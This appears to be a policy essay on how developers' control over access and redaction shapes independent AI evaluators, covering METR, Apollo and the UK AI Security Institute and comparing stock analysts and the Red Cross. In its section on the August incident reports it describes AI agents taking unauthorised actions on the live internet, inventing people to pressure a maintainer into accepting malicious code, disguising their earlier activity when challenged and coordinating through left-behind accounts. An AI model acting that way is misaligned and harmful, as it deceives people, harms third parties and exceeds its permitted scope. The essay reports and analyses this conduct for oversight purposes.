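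Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access and said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it could require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the information and share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about risk.

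### What Anthropic removed in November

A developer can redact an evaluator's report heavily without changing its conclusion, as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment of research acceleration. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

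METR began work on this assessment on 12 August, before the September pledges, so its terms may differ from those for the embedded team's later work.

The remaining public evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's main analysis, which used an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Under different assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR's view that the rate had roughly doubled rested partly on evidence outsiders can't see, and METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

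The assessment also included information that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its August risk report. There, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic let METR publish the private figures, though it could presumably have redacted them.

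Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

That argument is weaker when the reader is a legislature. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee for business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined on commercial grounds. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked again for a confidential copy within a week. A committee does not train AI models, so the main remaining danger is a leak. If Anthropic agreed, a body that doesn't depend on the company for access could check how far the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions.

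### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the most detailed public example of a narrower right to redact. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, each listing the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

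A separate rule covers conversations with employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a training method rewarded deception, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks. It also gives the company some control over leads that Apollo can't pursue alone, although a reported refusal would look bad for OpenAI.

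In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of partners and noted that the company had made the agreements voluntarily. But he argued that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access, because evaluators receive only the resources OpenAI thinks each assessment needs. The four engagements also differ in purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers and publish some findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but its work gives the public less of an independent check on the company.

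### How the terms change the choice

An evaluator with a guaranteed right to publish doesn't have to decide whether each criticism is worth a confrontation, because the developer has already been told to expect a report and the criticism goes into it with everything else. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. On that schedule, publishing a critical finding would be routine, and people would notice if a report didn't appear.

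In the earlier example, future access was worth 40 and dissent raised the risk of losing it by 30 percentage points, so the threshold for dissent was 12. Suppose a right to publish cuts the added risk to 5 points, because a developer that punished an evaluator for publishing would openly be breaking their agreement. The threshold then falls to 2. An evaluator with a one-in-ten chance of changing the developer's decision would dissent if the harm at stake exceeded 20, compared with 120 before.

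If redacting evidence halves the evaluator's chance of persuading anyone, the harm at stake has to exceed 40 to justify speaking. That is still far below 120, so on these invented numbers an evaluator should prefer a right to publish with heavy redactions to a free choice that the developer may punish.

If the developer can block the report, the evaluator can object privately, resign, or criticise the company using public information, but it can't lawfully publish what it found, even if it is willing to lose access. Readers can therefore infer very little from its silence.

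An evaluator might learn from internal records that a developer ran its main safety test on an older version of the model than the one it plans to release. The table shows what the public would then read if the developer used each power to the full.

| Developer's power | What the public would read |
|---|---|
| Approval of the whole report | Nothing from the evaluator about the fault |
| Silent exit | Nothing, and no sign that a review had begun |
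| Redaction of any non-public information | At most, that the evaluator finds the safety argument inadequate for confidential reasons |
| Redaction of listed secrets only | That the developer tested the wrong version, without the technical details of either model |

If a contract gives the developer a broad right to redact but doesn't protect the evaluator's conclusions, the developer could remove a conclusion along with the evidence, because a conclusion drawn from confidential records may count as non-public information. METR's freedom to state its main conclusions about Anthropic was therefore valuable, as was its right to tell readers when those conclusions depended on hidden material.

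Even when an evaluator's conclusion is protected, leaving the evidence unpublished does more damage in AI evaluation than it would in accounting, where auditors apply settled standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to verify. Two competent evaluators could disagree about the same records. If both publish only their verdicts, nobody else can tell which reasoned better, and the field can't develop standards from their work.

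A narrow right reduces this problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as a secret. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep editorial control, that the developer's right cover only sensitive information, and that the evaluator say whether a redaction matters to the conclusions. Their proposal works best when the secret is separate from the risk, as with a server password, and less well when the secret is the reason for concern.

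An exit clause distorts the record in a different way, because the developer can decide whether to stay after learning what the evaluator found. Suppose an evaluator reviews 100 developers and finds serious faults at 16, and half of those 16 withdraw. The public sees 92 reports, 8 of them critical, and will think serious faults are about half as common as the evaluator found. If the evaluator could name the companies that left, the public could treat those eight departures as a warning. The evaluator may also soften its private findings so that a company stays. The best defence of the clause in METR's pilot is that the four companies might not have joined without it, and that METR and the public learned more from this first attempt than they would have from a stricter one that no company joined.

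### Why developers want control

Developers have real secrets to protect, and embedded evaluators see more of them than remote testers do. Charnock and colleagues note that people working on site may see sensitive information unrelated to their assessment. The evaluators are also likely to work for rival developers. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an employee who learns how one company trains its models will still have that knowledge when advising or joining another.

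The information a company wants to keep secret can also be the evidence of danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Research acceleration is an extreme case, since competitors could learn what to copy from a full account of how AI speeds up one company's work. An evaluator that fears a race between developers should count that as a harm too. This makes Anthropic's redactions easier to defend but hard to judge from outside, because a company would remove much the same material whether it was protecting the world from faster AI or protecting its lead.

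Developers could address some of these concerns without controlling what evaluators publish. According to Reuters, the negotiators discussed having company employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Charnock and colleagues suggest background checks, separate work areas, limits on what evaluators may take off the premises, and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. Embedding can also improve security because confidential data can stay inside the building.

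These measures have drawbacks. If the ban on working at two companies covered only individuals, METR could send different people to each, but the field has only a few hundred staff, and fewer of them would be available for each project. If the ban covered whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator tied to a single developer would have no other embedded access if the two fell out, so the rule would make dissent riskier.

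Charnock and colleagues note that developers may worry that insiders will uncover improprieties and create legal or reputational trouble. This is another reason for developers to want control, but it deserves less sympathy. Clear rules can protect a company from careless accusations, but letting it redact findings because they are embarrassing would defeat the purpose of the review.

### Whether embedding invites capture

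Critics argue that no clause about publication can fix the underlying dependence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He notes that an accountant would normally have to step aside if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. That standard might disqualify much of the field, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them know each other.

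*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that developers largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what becomes public. Kalkar and colleagues expect embedding to make this arrangement seem normal and to narrow evaluation to the questions developers find useful, leaving less attention for how AI affects people in workplaces and public services. They want licensed evaluators and funding that the assessed company doesn't control. Some of them work for evaluation organisations that could benefit from such a system, but their description of who sets the terms closely matches the 2026 agreements.

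METR's record supports both sides. It published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic in November while six METR employees had desks there, which is evidence against simple capture. But METR also chose not to compare companies in the Frontier Risk Report, though nobody forced it to leave that out. A contract can stop a developer from deleting a criticism, but it can't make an evaluator write one, and social ties and the hope of being invited back influence that earlier decision.

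Even a frank report may change little. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy nonprofit, says outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, including a duty on companies to fix the faults testers find. The existing contracts also expire. Apollo's first assessment at OpenAI lasts four months, and Apollo's right to publish won't oblige OpenAI to invite it back.

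## The UK AI Security Institute and the models it was not given

Government testers can lose access too, and the developer may not be the one who decides. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Newspapers later reported that the White House had asked American developers to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. The institute had published an embarrassing report about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models a month earlier, but no public evidence connects that report to the lost access.

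### September and October 2026

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model meant for cybersecurity and life sciences. It has looser safeguards than Anthropic's general models and is available only to approved organisations. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit it to the institute but had let similar US organisations test it. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

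Anthropic partly explained this in its announcement, saying that only US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The same week, the institute tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, so it still had access to at least one American model with strong hacking abilities.

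On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported the White House's request. Politico traced it to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

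The request is therefore fairly well supported, though nobody confirmed it under their own name. The institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 is more certain, because its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it. It is less clear that the request caused the lack of access. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, but no public account gives the date the White House first asked.

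It is also unclear whether the institute tested the models released on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, but it relied on Politico's account of the request, and neither company had confirmed what it did. METR evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release, so Anthropic had not withheld that model from all outsiders.

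The administration official told Politico that the US wanted to go first "because they're American companies", and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. This makes some sense for a model that can find weaknesses in software, since whoever gets it first can repair their own systems sooner. But outside testing periods are already short. If a developer has a model ready ten days before launch and the US review takes a week, British testers get three days at most.

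On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the newspaper credited the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and said that the restored access also covered Google DeepMind. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when The Straits Times ran the story as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

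Narayan confirmed on 12 October that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release, and said Britain had worked closely with the US to secure this. He was "very confident" that it would be able to test the latest ones. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

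### What entitles the institute to a model

The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It receives models from developers under agreements that Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* describes as voluntary. These agreements can allow deep access. For example, the institute can switch off the filters that developers use to block hacking. But if an agreement is voluntary, a developer can presumably withhold its next model without breaking the law.

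No British statute appears to give the institute a right to access models. Narayan reportedly lobbied for access, but there is no sign that he or any other minister invoked a legal power to demand it. According to Butcher, the changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that Narayan was preparing in October would make companies that run critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. They did not concern access to models. In September, *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) described the institute's access as a system of patronage. It had depended on the goodwill of American developers, and officials now suspected that it also depended on the US government.

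The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also works under agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI had updated memoranda of understanding. But the centre belongs to a government with much more power over these companies. In June its parent, the Commerce Department, issued a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department feared that users could get around the models' safeguards, and it later lifted the restrictions.

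The same month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. OpenAI agreed, although Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). CNBC's sources said the government had to approve the partners who receive restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Given this record, developers will find it hard to refuse a White House request, whatever its legal force.

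Britain has no comparable leverage over companies based in California. It could pass a law requiring them to submit models before selling them in Britain, but a developer might face a British order to share a model and an American order not to. The law would help most when the developer, rather than the American government, was refusing access.

### The August incident reports

On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The institute had been running a hacking exercise in which AI agents looked for a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times, using seven models. In 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet.

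The institute (AISI) published its findings on 4 August. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The institute found no evidence of lasting harm.

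The report was embarrassing for the institute too. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task seem impossible to finish within the rules. The institute admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. It also stressed that the public could not use the models in the configurations it had tested. The finding was damaging, but it was not public dissent, because the institute did not say that either developer should have held a model back.

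Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 four weeks later. Someone who suspected retaliation could point out that Anthropic's model accounted for most of the misbehaviour, and that Anthropic withheld its new model the same week the institute was testing OpenAI's.

But American policy explains the same pattern even if nobody was retaliating. Anthropic says no foreign organisation had Mythos 5.1 at launch, so it did not single out the institute. The US government had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, before the incident. Its later request also covered OpenAI, whose model was responsible for only two of the 19 actions.

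Both developers also kept working with the institute. In its response to the August report, OpenAI thanked the institute for investigating and sharing the details, and said it looked forward to working together further. On 23 October, eleven days after Narayan's announcement, the institute and Anthropic each published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the model's actions had affected real people and organisations.

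After September, the institute was still willing to publish a study critical of an Anthropic model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

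An indirect link remains possible. Reuters mentioned a series of incidents as background to the White House's request. An American official might reasonably have hesitated to send a powerful hacking model to an institute whose agents had acted on the open internet for up to three days before anyone noticed. That hesitation would have been a reaction to a security failure rather than to criticism. Nobody has reported that anyone in the administration reasoned this way, and the official who spoke to Politico gave a different explanation.

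After the incident and a similar accident at Irregular, OpenAI said it would review how it handles evaluators' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. A stricter policy could be sensible and still make some tests less informative. An evaluator that discloses an accident may therefore get more limited access even if the developer bears it no ill will, so evaluators have a reason to keep accidents quiet.

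### What silence buys when governments can intervene

In the earlier arithmetic, the weight on each future round, d, allows for the chance that access ends anyway. The British case suggests that this chance may be higher than an evaluator would guess from its relationship with the developer alone. With the original numbers (q = 0.3, A = 10 and d = 0.8), dissent was worthwhile if its value exceeded 12. If there is also a 20% chance before each round that a government ends the access for good, d falls to 0.64 and the threshold to about 5.3.

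The institute's access reportedly came back within weeks, so assuming a permanent loss is probably too pessimistic. If a government has a 20% chance of blocking each round but later rounds can still go ahead, every future round is worth 20% less and the threshold is 9.6. The evaluator still gains less from silence than it seemed to, because it gives up the chance to speak in order to protect access it may not get.

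The effect shrinks or reverses if speaking out also makes a government less helpful. An institute that embarrasses a leading American company might worry about Washington's reaction as well as the company's. If that worry raised q from 0.3 to 0.4, the threshold with temporary interruptions would be 12.8, slightly higher than when the calculation left governments out. Nothing in the dispute suggests that the White House was punishing criticism, but evaluators may fear it anyway.

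Evaluators may also misread what happens to other evaluators. For about two weeks in September, the public knew that Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute but did not know about the White House's request. Another evaluator could easily have seen the withholding as punishment for the August report and toned down its next report.

### Pressure from a tester's own government

One advantage of a government institute is that its ministers can take up its case with another government, which METR or Apollo could not easily arrange. But a minister asking Washington for access also has a reason to want the institute to avoid embarrassing American companies. There is no public evidence that British ministers pressed the institute to do so, and its October study is some evidence that they did not.

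There is more evidence of political influence over the American centre, though much of it comes from anonymous sources. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. An Associated Press story of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

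A month earlier, The Information had reported a more formal plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. A Commerce official said the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

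Politico named Cairncross's office as the source of the request to keep models from the British. If these reports are accurate, the office that wanted American tests to come first was also helping run the American tester. This could be ordinary coordination, since somebody has to decide the order of the tests. But an official with a stake in how a release goes may also be supervising the people who assess the model.

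The centre has little capacity to resist. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In April a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

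The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The reason is still not public. Staff turnover or political instructions might explain it, but the order of events doesn't establish the cause. ABC News reports that critics of the new arrangement fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. More funding would help with testing, but outsiders still couldn't check whether anyone had softened a result.

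Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that people in Britain feared in September that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. Groups from the left and the right were also asking the administration to release its AI security framework, which it had declined to make public. If the White House's request had stood, the government body with the earliest access to new American models would have been one that no longer published its results.

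## Stock analysts: what an unfavourable rating cost, before and after an equal-access rule

There are too few AI evaluators to measure what they lose by being critical, but researchers have measured something similar for stock analysts. Analysts at brokerages rate companies whose managers can help or ignore them. In the 1990s, American analysts who rated a company poorly seem to have received less information from its managers than analysts who rated it well. That difference disappears from the data after October 2000, when a new rule barred companies from giving important information only to selected analysts. But managers could still choose whose questions to answer, and analysts who rated the company well continued to get more chances to ask.

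### Why analysts need managers

Analysts forecast companies' earnings and recommend that investors buy, hold or sell their shares. They can work from financial filings and press releases, but they also want to talk to a company's executives. Investor relations officers often control that access. Brown, Call and colleagues (2018) surveyed 610 of these officers and describe them as gatekeepers who are also expected to portray the company favourably.

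Companies can retaliate against analysts for an unfavourable rating by barring them from meetings, cancelling appointments, not returning their calls and refusing their questions on conference calls, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006). In *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, cited reports that companies sometimes shut critical analysts out of calls and meetings to which they invited others. The SEC worried that analysts would slant their work to keep receiving information. Investors who wrote to the agency pointed out that most recommendations were to buy.

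### What the forecasts revealed

Companies rarely keep records of this kind of retaliation, so Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for its effects. They reasoned that an analyst who gets more help from managers should become better at forecasting the company's earnings. Using roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, they compared each analyst's accuracy, relative to other analysts, before and after a recommendation. The relative measure accounts for the fact that a company in trouble may become harder for everyone to forecast.

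Analysts who upgraded a company improved significantly more in relative accuracy than analysts who downgraded it. Chen and Matsumoto found a similar pattern in how often analysts issued forecasts on their own instead of alongside others. The downgraders' relative accuracy still rose, so they could still do their jobs, but they seem to have missed out on extra help that friendlier analysts received.

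Chen and Matsumoto never observed a manager withholding information. The best support for their explanation is that the gap existed before the SEC's rule but not after it, since a rule about disclosure shouldn't change analysts' skill. However, their data cover about seven years before the rule and only 20 months after it, so they could have missed a smaller effect that persisted. Those 20 months also included much of the dot-com crash, which may have changed how managers and analysts dealt with each other. The university's summary concluded only that the rule "may be marginally effective".

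### What Regulation Fair Disclosure requires

The rule, usually called Regulation FD, took effect on 23 October 2000. If a company intentionally gives material non-public information to an analyst, or to an investor who is likely to trade on it, it must publish that information at the same time. If it does so by accident, it must publish promptly, generally within 24 hours of a senior official realising the mistake. Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important to an investment decision. The SEC warned that a manager who privately tells an analyst, or even hints, that earnings will match the forecasts has probably broken the rule.

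The rule limits what managers can tell analysts in private, but it still allows private conversations. Managers can share minor facts that would mean little to an ordinary investor, and a skilled analyst can combine these into what the SEC called a "mosaic" that is material as a whole. The rule does not oblige a manager to meet a particular analyst or take her question, so a company can still favour some analysts over others.

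Some companies and lawyers predicted that managers would stop talking to outsiders for fear of breaking the rule. Others replied that market pressure would keep them talking. The SEC narrowed its proposal in response and made clear that the rule gave investors no new grounds to sue. A company could still share undisclosed information with its lawyers and accountants, with anyone who expressly agreed to keep it confidential, and, under the rule as adopted, with credit rating agencies that published their ratings.

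### Who gets to ask a question

Companies discuss their quarterly results with analysts on conference calls. Everyone on the call hears the same answers, but the analyst who asks a question benefits most because she can use it to fill a gap in her own research. *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (Mayew, 2008) examined who got to ask questions, using transcripts of American calls from 2002 to 2005, after the rule took effect.

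Analysts with more favourable recommendations of a company were more likely to ask a question on its calls. Analysts without much prestige participated less after downgrading a company, relative to analysts who changed their recommendations in other ways. Prestigious analysts had no measurable loss of access on the calls after a downgrade.

Cohen, Lou and Malloy (2013), in *Playing Favorites*, confirmed the general pattern in American calls from 2003 to 2015. They also asked InterCall, a firm that ran most large companies' calls, how companies chose who asked questions. Typically, a team that includes the chief executive or finance chief sees who is on the line and who wants to speak. The team then tells the operator, over a private connection, whom to call on and when.

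On average, about four of the ten analysts covering a company got to speak on a call. Cohen and colleagues scored recommendations from 1 for a strong sell to 5 for a strong buy, and averaged each analyst's scores over the previous year. An analyst whose average was one point higher was about 6 percentage points more likely to speak, compared with a typical chance of 38%. If the effect is the same at every step of the scale, the chance for an analyst who rated a company "sell" instead of "buy" for a year would fall from 38% to 26%. She would speak on about one of the company's four calls that year instead of one and a half.

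That penalty is modest, and some of it may not be a penalty, because pessimistic analysts may ask to speak less often. Cohen and colleagues could not obtain the lists of people waiting to ask questions, and they acknowledge that they can't prove companies turned anyone away. But they have good indirect evidence. Companies favoured friendly analysts more when they had only just met earnings forecasts, and shortly before they issued new shares, when a high share price was especially valuable. Pessimistic analysts had no obvious reason to ask to speak less at those times.

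They also found that companies that favoured friendly analysts tended to report worse earnings surprises later, and that their shares did worse around the next announcement. The pattern did not appear in calls that ended because nobody had any more questions, where management presumably hadn't excluded anyone. Investors who bought shares after the friendlier calls therefore seem to have done worse because critics were not heard. In 2013 Colin Gillis, an analyst sceptical of Amazon, told The Seattle Times that he could not get a question in on the company's calls. Amazon missed analysts' expectations for both earnings and revenue the following quarter.

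### Private conversations after the rule

Private contact is harder to study than conference calls. For *Private Interaction Between Firm Management and Sell-Side Analysts*, Soltes (2013) persuaded one large American company to record all its private contacts with analysts for a year from November 2010. The company recorded 75, mostly by phone, and public sources would have revealed only 21% of them. Of the 27 analysts who published forecasts for the company, 16 had private contact with its managers.

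Soltes found that, after allowing for differences such as experience, analysts who rated the company a "buy" were more likely than neutral ones to have contact with its managers in a given month. But those who rated it a "strong buy" had no clear advantage over the neutral ones, so more praise did not reliably go with more access. Nobody in the sample rated the company a "sell", perhaps because it was a good company or because analysts feared the consequences of criticising it. The records therefore don't show how its managers would have treated a real critic.

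Researchers disagree about how much private access was still worth after Regulation FD. In a 2012 summary of an earlier draft, Soltes reported that private contact did not significantly improve the accuracy of analysts' earnings forecasts. It helped them in other ways, such as by letting them introduce clients to the company's managers. But Green, Jame and colleagues (2014) found in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* that brokerages that hosted investor conferences for companies issued more accurate forecasts than other brokerages. Their analysts' changes of recommendation also moved share prices more, especially in the days after a conference. Soltes studied one company, so Green and colleagues' result is probably more representative of the market as a whole. But brokerages that host conferences may also differ from others in resources or skill.

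Other studies credit the rule with more success. Green and colleagues, in the 2015 version of their paper, cite Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson for the view that it largely ended the benefits of access. Cohen and colleagues list several studies that found it had curtailed selective disclosure. But *Private Communication Between Managers and Financial Analysts* (2021), which used taxi rides in New York City to study private contact, concluded that its results cast doubt on whether the rule had levelled the playing field.

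These findings conflict less than they seem to, because managers may well have stopped giving favoured analysts advance word of earnings but continued to give them useful background. *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2015), which draws on a survey of 365 analysts and 18 follow-up interviews, found that analysts still considered private communication with managers more useful for forecasts and recommendations than their own primary research or the company's latest filings. The analysts also said that forecasts and recommendations well below the consensus often made them more credible with their investing clients. An analyst who criticises a company may therefore lose some of its managers' attention but gain credibility with her clients.

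### How far this applies to AI evaluators

The analysts' experience supports the worry that companies treat critics worse, but the same reduction in access would usually harm an AI evaluator more. An analyst whom a company stops talking to can still read its filings, listen to its calls and promptly publish a "sell" rating. An AI evaluator that doesn't receive a model before release can't test it until the public can, which is too late to influence the launch.

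Analysts also get their income from brokerages, not directly from the companies they rate, and investors who trade through those brokerages want to know when a share is overpriced. Analysts aren't fully independent, because some brokerages also earn fees from helping the same companies sell shares, and their analysts tend to be more optimistic about those companies. But few AI evaluators have clients who can profit directly from a frank opinion and return to whoever provided it.

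Mayew's result about prestige may be the most useful for interpreting the AI cases. Anthropic continued to work with METR after METR criticised its risk reports, but METR is one of the best-known evaluators in the field. If developers behave like the managers in Mayew's sample, a newer evaluator could lose access for publishing the same criticism.

It would be very hard to check this with data. Cohen and colleagues could detect a difference of 6 percentage points because they had thousands of companies and analysts. A researcher would need roughly 1,000 observations of critics and 1,000 of other evaluators to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 38% to 32% at the usual significance level. AI evaluation has nowhere near that many, so developers could be penalising critics about as much as companies penalised pessimistic analysts without anyone being able to tell.

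An equal-access rule for AI would also have to work differently from Regulation FD. A company can publish an earnings figure to everyone, but a developer can't safely publish a description of its security systems or a model that lacks safeguards. Evaluators usually see these under confidentiality agreements, and Regulation FD exempts disclosures made that way. A rule for AI would more plausibly require a developer that shares a model with one approved evaluator to offer it to the others on the same terms, but the developer could comply by not sharing the model at all. Investors would probably punish a listed company that stopped talking to analysts, but a developer that stopped outside testing might lose little unless a law required the testing.

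Even if developers kept sharing their models, they could still favour some evaluators in other ways, such as answering their questions faster. Slow replies are easier to excuse than a withheld model, so developers might retaliate more often. The rule would then do little to protect evaluators who dissent, since a partial loss of access can deter them as much as a total one if it is more likely.

The studies of conference calls cannot show whether Regulation FD pushed managers towards subtler favouritism of this kind, because Mayew's transcripts and those of Cohen and colleagues all date from after the rule. Managers may have started to favour friendly questioners because of the rule, or may have done so all along.

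## The Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières: confidentiality or speaking out

Stock analysts mostly choose between candour and access one rating at a time, but two humanitarian organisations have set opposite policies on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits prisoners and works in war zones, and keeps its findings confidential so that governments will let it in. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which sends doctors to wars and disasters, reserves the right to speak publicly, and governments have sometimes expelled it. The ICRC has published the limits of its confidentiality.

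### The ICRC's conditions for speaking out

In 1981 the ICRC adopted guidelines on responding to violations of the laws of war, which it replaced with *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross in the event of violations* (2005). It published them partly so that governments could predict what it would do. When it learns that a government or armed group has broken those laws, it first raises the matter privately with those responsible. It believes officials talk more candidly in private, and that confidentiality gives it the best possible access to victims. Officials may not publish any part of its reports either, so they can't quote only the flattering passages.

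In return, the ICRC expects the authorities to take account of its recommendations. If they don't, it may quietly ask other governments to press them. It may also say publicly that its talks are going badly, without describing the abuses in detail, partly so that nobody mistakes its silence for approval. As a last resort it may publicly condemn specific violations, if all of these conditions hold:

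- The violations are major, and the offender has repeated them or is likely to.
- ICRC staff saw the violations, or reliable and verifiable sources establish them.
- Private talks, and any quiet appeals to others, have failed to stop them.
- Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

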